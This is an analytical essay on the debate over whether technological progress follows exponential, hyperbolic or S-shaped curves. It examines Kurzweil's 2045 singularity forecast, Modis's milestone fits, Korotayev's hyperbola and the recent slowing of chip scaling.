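# The S-curve objection to accelerating change and the technological singularity

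## Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth in the case for a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technology, above all machine intelligence, improves so fast that past experience offers little guide to what follows. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, and Vernor Vinge popularised the name "technological singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would happen in 2045 and offered a theory to support his prediction. Much of the dispute about that theory concerns the shape of the curve that technological progress follows.

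### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil calls his theory the law of accelerating returns. He sets it out at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and point by point in an essay, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution builds on its own products, because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand; their successors design computers on computers.
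2. Technology continues biological evolution and obeys the same feedback. Innovators improve things by multiples, not by fixed amounts, so capability grows exponentially.
3. Success attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. The computing power that a dollar buys took three years to double around 1900, two years around 1950 and about one year when Kurzweil wrote.
4. Any single paradigm, meaning one way of doing a task, such as computing with vacuum tubes, eventually runs out of room. Another then takes over and the overall growth continues.
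5. The record bears this out. The power of information technology doubles about every year, and the rate at which new paradigms arrive doubles every decade.
6. Machines match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then redesign themselves faster than unaided people can follow.
7. The singularity therefore arrives around 2045.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from a calculation about hardware, which the forecasting project AI Impacts retraces in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil puts the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing, so the machines made in one year will match that capacity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's production will have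 a billion times human capacity. Kurzweil chooses the later date because he thinks the earlier change is too small to count. AI Impacts finds this hard to follow, with good reason, since adding the computing capacity of all human brains every year already sounds disruptive enough.

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in some fifteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every six months. (Kurzweil (2005) gives a higher figure for 2030 in *A singularity q + a*, which makes it one every eight months.) Doubling once a year would multiply computing power by only about 33,000 in that time. The 2045 date therefore depends on a doubling time that keeps shrinking, but in *The Singularity is Nearer* Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the year he gave in 2005. He nevertheless keeps 2045, and according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató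 szerint*, a Hungarian news report of September 2026, he still stands by his old forecasts.

### The S-curve objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, is the most persistent critic of this argument. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from a law of natural growth. Rabbits in a fenced field, or buyers of a new product, increase in proportion to both their current number and the room left for more. While there is plenty of room, growth looks exponential. As room runs out, growth slows and the total levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-curve. Modis holds that every real exponential trend is the early part of such a curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken this early part for the whole curve. Kurzweil accepts that ceilings exist but expects new paradigms to keep growth going until long after the singularity.

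### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each equal period:

X(t) = X₀ · e^(rt)

Here X₀ is the starting amount and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/r. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, gives the examples of a bank balance that earns 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year, which doubles in about 23.

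Logistic growth follows the S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, where X reaches half of M, and a is the initial percentage growth rate. At any later time the percentage growth rate is a(1 − X/M), so it is still 90% of a when X is a tenth of M and falls to half of a at the inflection point.

Hyperbolic growth has a date built into it:

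X(t) = C / (t* − t)

C only sets the scale. X doubles whenever the time left before t* halves. With forty years to go, the next doubling takes twenty years, the one after that ten, then five, then two and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into the forty years, so X passes every finite number before t*. This is a mathematical singularity, and neither of the other two curves has one. An exponential curve, however steep, has a finite value on every date, and a logistic curve never passes M.

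Whether growth is exponential or explosive depends on how strongly knowledge feeds back into its own growth. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg reviews models in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where φ sets the strength of this feedback. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date, and the curve is a hyperbola when φ equals 2.

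Growth in Kurzweil's own equations stays finite at every date. Knowledge speeds up innovation and innovation adds to knowledge, which alone gives exponential growth. He also assumes that the resources for computing grow exponentially, which gives a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. Sandberg questions why those resources should follow a fixed schedule, since a society that knows more could also invest more. If knowledge feeds back into resources, the same equations reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil had considered stronger feedback in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He thought an exponent above 1 was hard to justify in theory and infinite information was too unlikely to accept.

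Sandberg notes that several researchers closely fitted a hyperbola to world population, but population has fallen below the curve since 1970. Felten goes further in a post for Princeton CITP, claiming that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed this in a comment under the post, arguing that annual population growth rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He seems to be right about the long run. He also expected growth rates to stop rising at some point, as the population data since 1970 would suggest.

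### What Kurzweil means by the word

None of this directly refutes Kurzweil, because he does not forecast a mathematical singularity. He uses the function 1/x to explain the term's origin but adds that technology's growth rates will stay finite, though extreme enough to look vertical to people without enhanced minds. In the later book, he calls the word a metaphor, referring to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer cannot see.

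An exponential curve has no special point, so its shape can't support a date for the singularity. Kurzweil describes a "knee" where the trend begins to look explosive, and in 2005 he placed the world near it. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, drew one exponential on four vertical scales and showed that the knee's position depends on the scale, with the apparent knee moving from time 70 to time 7. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a threshold he chose, machine intelligence a billion times that of human brains, and a different threshold would give a different year.

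### Why early data cannot tell the curves apart

Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−a(t − t₀)) in the logistic formula is huge and the 1 beside it hardly matters. Drop the 1 and the formula becomes a pure exponential, M · e^(a(t − t₀)). This is the exponential that matches the S-curve's early phase. Dividing it by the full logistic gives

exponential / logistic = 1 + e^(a(t − t₀))

Penetration, p, is the share of the ceiling reached so far. Since p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), the last term above equals p/(1 − p). The matching exponential therefore exceeds the logistic by p/(1 − p) of the logistic's current level, which is 11% at a penetration of 10%, 15% at 13%, and 100% at the midpoint. Modis gives the same figures but mistakenly describes them as fractions of the ceiling. As a fraction of the ceiling, the gap is p²/(1 − p), which is only 1.1% at a penetration of 10%.

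Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who sees lily pads on less than 1% of the water, goes on holiday, and returns a few weeks later to find that seven doublings have covered the lake. He uses the story to show how exponential growth catches people out, but the size of the lake also limits that growth. Suppose a pond has room for 1,000 pads and starts with about ten, and that their number would double every week if space were unlimited.

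| Week | Exponential | Logistic | Penetration | Gap, as share of logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 80 | 74 | 7% | 8% |
| 4 | 160 | 138 | 14% | 16% |
| 5 | 320 | 242 | 24% | 32% |
| 6 | 640 | 390 | 39% | 64% |
| 7 | 1,280 | 561 | 56% | 128% |

Until week 4, an owner who can count pads only to within 10% has no reason to doubt that the growth is exponential, and he cannot tell how big the pond is. If the pond had room for 10,000 pads, it would have 79 in week 3 instead of 74, a difference too small for him to detect.

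Real forecasters have a harder task, because they do not know the matching exponential in advance and must fit one to the data. The fitted growth rate then already reflects some of the slowdown. An exponential through the counts for weeks 0 and 3 grows by 96% a week instead of 100%, and it misses the two counts in between by less than 2%. By week 7 it gives about 1,080 pads, which is more than the pond can hold and nearly twice the true number. Similarly, Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did, although by then production had reached some 20% of the ceiling he estimated.

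Modis takes a 15% gap between an exponential and a logistic curve as the point where nobody could confuse the two. By that standard, a trend that still looks exponential has probably reached less than 13% of its ceiling, which would put the ceiling at more than seven times today's level. It might be ten times or a billion times that level, and we can't tell which from the data. A clean exponential record is therefore no evidence against a ceiling, or that one is close. To argue that the ceiling is close, Modis has to rely on past cases of growth instead.

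### R-squared and logarithmic plots

Kurzweil reports R² for his exponential fits. R² measures the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, with 1 being a perfect score. Modis objects that a high R² does not show that the curve is the right one. He gives the example of two straight lines, one steep and one nearly flat, which are perfectly correlated even though either would describe the other very badly. The example is a little unfair, since a standard least-squares fit would have corrected the slope.

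His conclusion still holds. When data rise by a large factor, almost any rising curve accounts for most of the variation. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the eight logistic counts in the table, which amounts to fitting an exponential, gives an R² of 0.99, although by week 7 the pond is more than half full and weekly growth has dropped from 98% to 44%. The same line predicts about 4,070 pads in week 10, when the logistic curve gives 911. The counts lie below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, a pattern that shows the growth is not exponential but that R² alone does not reveal.

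Logarithmic plots also make a slowdown hard to see. Each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten, so an exponential becomes a straight line and a logistic becomes a straight line that eventually bends over. Kurzweil plots the computing power that a dollar buys from 1939 to 2023 on an axis that covers about seventeen powers of ten. At that scale, a shortfall by half takes up less than a fiftieth of the chart's height. The plot is good evidence that growth stayed close to exponential over eight decades, but a recent slowdown could easily be missed. Yet Kurzweil has used such a chart as a forecast. According to the NZ Herald, he showed a reporter a line that climbed through 85 years of computing and said it showed why the singularity was only 20 years away. Modis accuses Kurzweil of extending straight lines on logarithmic paper, which is what Kurzweil criticises others for doing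 on ordinary graph paper.

Modis has a related complaint about the double exponentials. Kurzweil finds them only in ratios such as calculations per second per $1,000, where he divides rising performance by falling cost. If performance and cost each follow a logistic curve, their ratio may grow faster or slower than an exponential. Modis would fit each curve separately before dividing.

Modis proposes chi-square as a better measure of fit than R². It adds up the squared misses after scaling each by the expected error, so lower is better. For the real GDP of the United States, which Kurzweil presents as exponential, Modis reports a chi-square of 1,112 for a logistic and 3,250 for an exponential. The difference is sizeable, but it proves less than he thinks. A logistic approaches an exponential as its ceiling rises, so the best logistic can never fit worse, and its extra adjustable number helps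 it fit better. A good fit also has a chi-square close to the number of data points, and yearly GDP figures since the late 1920s supply only about eighty, so either both curves fit badly or the assumed errors are too small. A harder test would fit both curves to the data up to some year and compare their forecasts with the later data.

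## Modis's reading of the milestone data that Kurzweil used

Modis has made one forecast that later events can test. In 2002 he fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to a list of turning points in the history of the universe, and published the dates each curve predicted for the next ones. Kurzweil later used the same list in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that change is accelerating, so the two interpret the same data differently.

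### How Modis built the list

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, wanted to measure how fast the world grows more complex. Complexity has no agreed measure, so he used the spacing of major events. He gathered thirteen timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, lists from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and one that the Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for him. Modis compiled one of the thirteen himself because, by his account, only Sagan's among the others covered the twentieth century, and not very precisely.

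The timelines held 302 events in all. Modis sorted them into time buckets, with wider buckets for earlier periods, and chose the widths so that each contained one cluster of events. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a canonical milestone, which gave 28 milestones, starting with the big bang. The last five, dated in years before 2000, are the Renaissance and the printing press (539); the industrial revolution (223); modern physics, cars and aeroplanes (100); nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor (50); and the internet and the sequencing of the human genome (5).

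He then defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, this gives

change = importance / time to the next milestone

Modis treats the change a milestone brought, which he also calls complexity, as the inverse of the gap before the next milestone. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore brought twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap. Oddly, this means that how much the internet changed the world in 1995 depends on when the next milestone arrives.

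Modis defends treating the milestones as equally important by arguing that the very greatest events must be roughly comparable, citing Pareto's rule that 20% of the milestones bring 80% of the complexity. But Pareto's rule implies the opposite, because the top items in a Pareto distribution differ from one another, in relative terms, as much as the items in the whole set do. The richest hundred people, for example, are not roughly equal in wealth. If AI turns out to matter ten times as much as the internet, his method can reflect this only through the date of the next milestone.

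### Two fits and their forecasts

The milestones crowd together so steeply that neither an exponential nor a logistic can describe them in calendar time. Modis therefore plotted change against the milestone's number in the list: 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 27, since the change brought by number 28 was not yet known. He fitted an exponential and a logistic life cycle, which is the bell-shaped curve that a logistic's growth rate follows. The fits give these forecasts, counting from the internet in 1995:

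| Milestone | Logistic: years after the previous one | Logistic: date | Exponential: years after the previous one | Exponential: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 38 | 2033 | 13.4 | 2009 |
| 30 | 45 | 2078 | 6.3 | 2015 |
| 31 | 69 | 2146 | 3.0 | 2018 |
| 32 | 124 | 2270 | 1.4 | 2020 |
| 33 | 245 | 2515 | 0.7 | 2021 |

(The gaps come from the 2002 paper and the dates from a later update, whose exponential differs very slightly. The 2002 paper itself gave 2038 and 2083 for the next two logistic milestones, because it counted from 2000.)

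On the exponential fit, each gap is shorter than the last by a factor r of about 2.1. If the first gap is g, all the future gaps together come to

g + g/r + g/r² + … = g · r/(r − 1)

With g at about 13.5 years, the sum is about 26 years, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2021. When Modis returned to the subject in 2012, he put this moment in 2022 or 2023, slightly later than his own gaps imply.

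The same sum works from any milestone onwards, so the time left before the end date t* is always r/(r − 1) times the current gap. Turning this round gives the number of milestones per year:

milestones per year = [r/(r − 1)] / (t* − t) ≈ 1.9 / (t* − t)

This is a hyperbola, so growth that is exponential in milestone number is hyperbolic in calendar time, with a mathematical singularity at t*. Modis treated this as a reason to reject the exponential. He pointed out that it would mean people alive in 2026 had witnessed all the change that could ever take place.

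His other reason was that the logistic fits better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance that a correct curve would miss the data by at least as much as the fitted curve does. Statisticians usually reject a curve when that chance is below 5%, so they wouldn't reject the exponential either. The logistic's advantage would still be respectable evidence if the error bars were sound. But the milestones of the last hundred years had only one entry each, so there was no spread from which to calculate an error, and Modis says that he arbitrarily gave them the average error.

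In his later update, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), Modis notes that the trend is purely exponential until about the fall of Rome, and that the exponential and logistic fits differ noticeably only at the last data point. That point is the 45-year gap between nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor (1950) and the internet (1995). The exponential fit would have put the gap at about 29 years. Counting the personal computer as a milestone of the late 1970s would have removed most of the evidence for a slowdown. Modis wrote in 2006 that there were too many uncertainties to take these fits seriously.

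### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil plotted the time to the next event against the number of years before the present, with both axes logarithmic, and the milestones fell close to a straight line. Modis complained that Kurzweil had not checked the data. Boyer's list had no dates until Modis supplied them, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other twelve lists had heavily influenced these two. One list was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Kurzweil also counted Modis's average of thirteen of the lists as a separate source, and so claimed fifteen independent ones. The complaint is fair, but all of these weaknesses except the double counting also affect Modis's own fits.

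In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that one of Kurzweil's milestone charts stopped about thirty years short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *THE SINGULARITY*, he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot is not valid, and that the plot's only purpose is to show that something "has in fact accelerated in the past". He wrote that forecasting requires an ordinary time axis and an analysis of whether the trend will saturate.

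He is right about the plot, because its horizontal axis counts years before the present, so a straight line brings the gaps between milestones to zero at the present, whichever year that is. But this means the chart can't support a singularity in 2045 either. It also doesn't support Kurzweil's claim that the rate of new paradigms doubles every decade, because the doubling time on a hyperbola keeps changing.

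### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, who studies big history (history from the big bang onwards), did what Kurzweil had not done and fitted a curve to the milestones in calendar time. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted the gaps into milestones per year, y, and found

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999. By the formula above, a constant of 2.054 means that each gap is about half as long as the one before. Korotayev is amused that Kurzweil printed a graph of 1/x a few pages after his milestone charts without noticing that they had the same shape.

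Korotayev had at first distrusted the choice and dating of the milestones. He changed his mind because of a second list, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled from entirely different sources without knowing of Modis's work. The two lists have little in common for most of the period between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans, yet Panov's gives a singularity in 2027 and a constant of about 1.9. World population also seemed to point to a similar date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to it that reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

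The exact dates deserve little weight. Panov's own calculation from his list had given 2004, and another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, got 1981 from a different list. The high R² does little to support a particular date, because moving the end date by a few years barely affects any points except the most recent. Korotayev admits "a very high degree of coincidence" in the dates.

Korotayev doesn't expect the pace of change to explode in 2029. World population stopped following its hyperbolic curve about half a century before the date when the curve would have reached infinity. He thinks the milestones are leaving their curve in the same way, and he reads 2029 as a sign of an inflection point after which the pace of change falls. He therefore agrees with Modis about the future, although the curve he fits to the milestones has a singularity.

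A plausible mechanism for this is that more people means more inventors, and inventions in turn support more people. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 from one of Panov's turning points to the next, while the time between turning points shrank by about the same factor. If the number of people sets the pace, milestones should slow down as population growth does. But the argument fails if machines take over the inventing, as Kurzweil predicts.

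### Fading memory

Lists like these may show acceleration simply because people remember recent events better. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber compiled a list in which the intervals between notable events seem to shrink to zero within a few decades. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he then asked whether this was only a by-product of how humans allocate memory to the past. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) suggests that people and history books give the same amount of space to each successively longer stretch of the past. That would explain why there have always been prophets who think the end is near.

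This rule alone could produce the whole pattern. If important events have always happened at a constant rate, but an event's chance of making the list is inversely proportional to its age, then the period from 100 to 200 years ago supplies as many entries as the period from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. The gaps between entries shrink towards the compiler's own present, and the list follows a hyperbola even though the events did not accelerate. Two people working separately around the year 2000 would also get similar dates, so the agreement between Modis and Panov doesn't show that the acceleration is real. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated a singularity for 1921, which fits this explanation, although a second version of his calculation gave 2025. Population figures, which don't depend on anyone's choice of events, also show acceleration, so some of it is probably genuine. It is unknown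 how much of the acceleration in the milestones is genuine.

Modis's buckets have the same effect, because wider buckets merge more events. For example, he counts the formation of the first particles and the first atoms as part of one milestone, the big bang. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, counted the cosmic transitions separately and found that they came less and less often for a few billion years after the big bang. This contradicts Modis's hypothesis that a single law of growth has held from the beginning.

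In 2012 Modis conceded that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He answered this objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which repeats the analysis with 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. He argues that people don't forget the handful of greatest events in 700,000 years, and that the six milestones since the Renaissance largely determine the fit. The second point has some force, because people haven't forgotten recent milestones such as the steam engine. But six milestones have only five gaps between them, which is little data for fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters.

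The new list is no more independent than the old one. It draws on 128 events, and Modis took 25 of the entries from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates but names only two who contributed, each of whom suggested one or two additions after seeing a list. The dates also changed. The old list put the emergence of *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and the taming of fire at 325,000, while the new one puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at about 267,000. Changes that far back barely affect the forecast, but they show how uncertain the dating can be.

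### The forecasts since 2002

The exponential fit predicted five new milestones by 2021, and Modis reported in his 2022 update that none had appeared. He wrote that there had been many small advances but nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. The exponential fit has clearly failed, because even if a generous compiler might count smartphones and social media as the milestone due in 2009, nobody could find an endless series of milestones by 2021. Korotayev's hyperbola, taken literally, does little better, since it puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020 and 2024.

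The same update offered a theoretical reason to expect a decline. Modis holds that complexity in general rises and then falls as disorder (entropy) increases. When cream mixes into coffee, for example, the cup is simple to describe at the start and end but complicated in between. But the argument applies to closed systems, and he acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is an open one. Even if the argument did apply, the date of the peak would still have to be estimated from the milestones.

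For the milestone due in 2033, Modis suggested a cluster of achievements in fields such as AI, robotics and nanotechnology. Three years later he decided that AI had already arrived. He now counts AI, big data and social media together as a milestone comparable to the internet, dates it to 2023 and expects the next one between 2050 and 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps the date for AI and puts the next cluster around 2050, but he calls the method approximate and presents it "primarily as a heuristic indicator".

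The gap between the internet and AI is thus 28 years. The logistic fit predicted 38 years and the exponential about 13, so the logistic was off by ten years and the exponential by about fifteen. This modestly favours Modis, but the evidence is weaker because he chose both the milestone and its date. He could have dated it much earlier, since social media, which is part of the same cluster, had spread widely well before 2023. In 2006 he had also hedged by expecting the next milestone anywhere from 13.4 to 38 years after 1995, a range that covers both fits.

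A bigger problem for Modis's claim that change has peaked is that the gaps between milestones in his 2025 list are still getting shorter. From the Renaissance to AI, they are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. The shrinking has slowed. The first two steps each cut the gap by a factor of more than two, and the last two by factors of only about 1.3 and 1.6. That is some evidence that the curve is bending, but milestones have not yet begun to arrive less often. They do so only in the forecast, which has a gap of 27 to 29 years up to the next milestone and then one of 35 to 40 years.

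Across these five gaps, each interval is shorter than the last by an average factor of about 1.8. If that continued, the next milestone would come around 2038 instead of 2050, and the milestones would converge on a date in the late 2050s. On this kind of reasoning, counting AI as a milestone therefore delays a singularity by more than thirty years but doesn't rule it out. A new milestone in the 2030s would be strong evidence against Modis's curve, if people could agree beforehand on what qualifies as one.

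## Whether successive S-curves add up to exponential growth: the case of computing

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that a new paradigm takes over when the old one levels off. His main example is computing, which has more than a century of numerical records, and his argument does not depend on milestones.

### Five paradigms and a sixth

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. He sorted them into five paradigms: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of wartime codebreakers, vacuum-tube computers, computers with separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Each paradigm follows its own S-curve. For example, transistors took over when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep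 the vacuum. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and thought three-dimensional chips would come next.

Kurzweil also answers the comparison with rabbits. Technology draws on the tools each stage supplies and on human ingenuity in changing markets, and he considers both practically unlimited. Matter and energy set a final limit, but he doesn't expect computing to get near it this century.

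### The condition for an exponential envelope

Suppose each paradigm has a ceiling r times as high as the last one's, and a new paradigm arrives every T years. If the first ceiling is M, the envelope after t years is roughly

M · r^(t/T)

This is an exponential, and its doubling time is

T · ln 2 / ln r

If each ceiling is ten times the last (r = 10) and a new S-curve arrives every ten years (T = 10 years), the envelope doubles about every three years. It doubles every 6.3 years if each ceiling is only three times the last, and every six years if the steps are tenfold but come twenty years apart. Growth slows for as long as r keeps falling or T keeps lengthening, and it stops if no successor appears. Kurzweil's double exponential requires r to keep rising or T to keep shrinking.

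A succession of S-curves can therefore produce almost any overall shape, so the claim that growth is exponential needs evidence about r and T. Kurzweil points out that one computing paradigm has already replaced another four times. But his list doesn't support his claim that the rate at which new paradigms appear doubles every decade. Relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors together led for about a quarter of a century, whereas integrated circuits have now led for some sixty years. He could reply that those sixty years contained many smaller paradigms, but then the number of shifts depends on how finely one counts.

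It is also doubtful that individual technologies follow neat S-curves. Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, traced the performance of 14 technologies in four markets and found that most did not follow an S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because a flat stretch is weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling, and a new technology may not arrive just as the old one fades. The formula above still holds, because it depends only on the size and timing of the steps.

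### Envelopes that level off

Modis replies that the envelope of successive S-curves is itself an S-curve, and he cites two examples from other researchers' work. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the waves together form a larger logistic curve, which also levels off.

But both examples have an obvious ceiling, because there are only so many stable elements and a country needs only so much track. Computing must have a ceiling too, but nobody can work it out in the same way, and it may be very far off. The examples show that an envelope can level off, but not whether the envelope of computing will do so before 2045.

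Modis has a method for estimating how close an envelope is to its ceiling. He builds a large logistic out of small ones and finds that the small ones last longest around the middle of the large one. They are shorter near both ends. The length of a product's life cycle, compared with the longest in the series, therefore gives the penetration of the whole technology:

| Life cycle, relative to the longest | Penetration, before the midpoint | Penetration, after the midpoint |
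|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.41 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.17 | 3% | 97% |

Modis imagines a worker who loads computers onto lorries and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The worker can conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same faster change as a sign of acceleration.

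The size of the improvement from one product to the next could settle whether Modis or Kurzweil is right, which life cycles alone cannot do. In Modis's construction, the improvements shrink along with the life cycles, so when a technology is near its ceiling, new products appear quickly but each improves little on the last. On Kurzweil's account, the improvements should stay large.

Modis tried the method on Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor, and the next two versions only a little over half as long, so he judged Windows to be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012 and expected its growth to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, from 2015 to 2021, longer than XP. By Modis's table, this moves the curve's midpoint from the early 2000s to the late 2010s. Because one product can shift the result that far, the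 method is not much use for forecasting.

### Multiplying a fixed number of S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove what happens when overall performance is the product of a fixed number of S-curves. In their simplified case, the curves are equally steep and their inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection point, every curve is in its exponential phase and the growth rates add up, so five curves together grow at five times the rate of one. Each curve drops out of the sum as it passes its inflection point, leaving four growing, then three, and so on. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of the way to its ceiling, and it levels off.

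The percentage growth rate falls throughout the middle stretch, although Ge and colleagues describe it as continuing exponential growth. On a logarithmic chart the line bends gently, and an observer could easily mistake it for a straight line over a short period.

Kurzweil has little reason to object to the multiplication, since he also writes that independent innovations multiply each other's effects, but he would object to the fixed number of curves. If new curves keep arriving and each eventually multiplies performance by r, the product follows his envelope. The theorem describes what follows if breakthroughs stop, but it can't be used to predict whether they will. Ge and colleagues devised the model to argue that AI progress may level off, and they acknowledge that the multiplicative assumption still needs substantial validation.

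### Airspeed records

A succession of S-curves sometimes stops. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of airspeed. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, and each raised the speed record until it reached its limit. The last limit was about 3,500 km/h, a record that has stood since 1976.

Physics did not impose this ceiling. The rocket-powered X-15, which took off under the wing of a bomber, had already flown about twice as fast in 1967. As the essay explains, governments and companies lacked the will to pay for anything better. An engineer who knew only that faster aircraft were possible would have wrongly expected the succession to continue. (The essay itself argues against assuming that AI is about to level off.)

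Modis similarly expects computing power to fall far short of Kurzweil's ultimate figures, mainly because people will stop wanting more of it, just as they stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators. So far, demand has grown. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) describes the chip industry's biggest boom ever, with manufacturers unable to build capacity fast enough. If computing stalls soon, the cause will probably be technical difficulty or cost.

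### The slowing of Moore's law

For decades, shrinking a transistor also made it faster without making the chip hotter, because engineers could lower the voltage along with the size. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described this relationship, now known as Dennard scaling, in 1974. It broke down around 2005, when lowering the voltage further would have let too much current leak through idle transistors. Clock speeds had already reached nearly 4 GHz and have since risen only to about 6 GHz, so manufacturers turned to putting several processor cores on each chip. In 2001, Kurzweil had counted on both the number of transistors and their speed doubling every two years, which together would quadruple computing power.

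The transistors themselves kept shrinking, but in smaller steps. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, aims for a new generation every two years. According to Gwennap, in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, its 3 nm chips were due three years after its 5 nm ones. (These names no longer correspond to any actual dimension of the transistor.) The envelope formula shows what such steps would mean if they went on repeating:

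| Step | Gain in logic density | Years | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 5 nm to 3 nm | 1.6–1.7 | about 3 | about 4 years |
| 3 nm to 2 nm | 1.2 | about 3 | about 11 years |
| 2 nm to A14 | 1.23 | about 3 | about 10 years |

The figures for density gains come from Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*, TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). These figures cover only logic circuits, and on-chip memory has shrunk less. Bits&Chips reports that memory cells shrank by just 5% in the first 3 nm process and not at all in the second. The 2 nm process has since shrunk them by about a sixth, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. Expectations have also fallen. Yeap and Lin, writing for TSMC, call a gain of just over 15% in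 overall chip density a "full node benefit", a phrase that once implied a doubling.

Costs have also risen. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that the move to 3 nm increased transistor density at best slightly more than it increased the price of a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips. Moore's law had mattered so much to the economy because it made transistors cheaper, but at 3 nm they got hardly any cheaper.

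TSMC's rivals have not solved this problem. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites estimates of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 2 nm process, against 238 million for Intel's and 231 million for Samsung's. TSMC has mass-produced 2 nm chips since 2025. Its next full generation, A14, is due in 2028, and *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that customers can now begin designing for it. A13, a refinement due in 2029, will reduce area by only another 6%.

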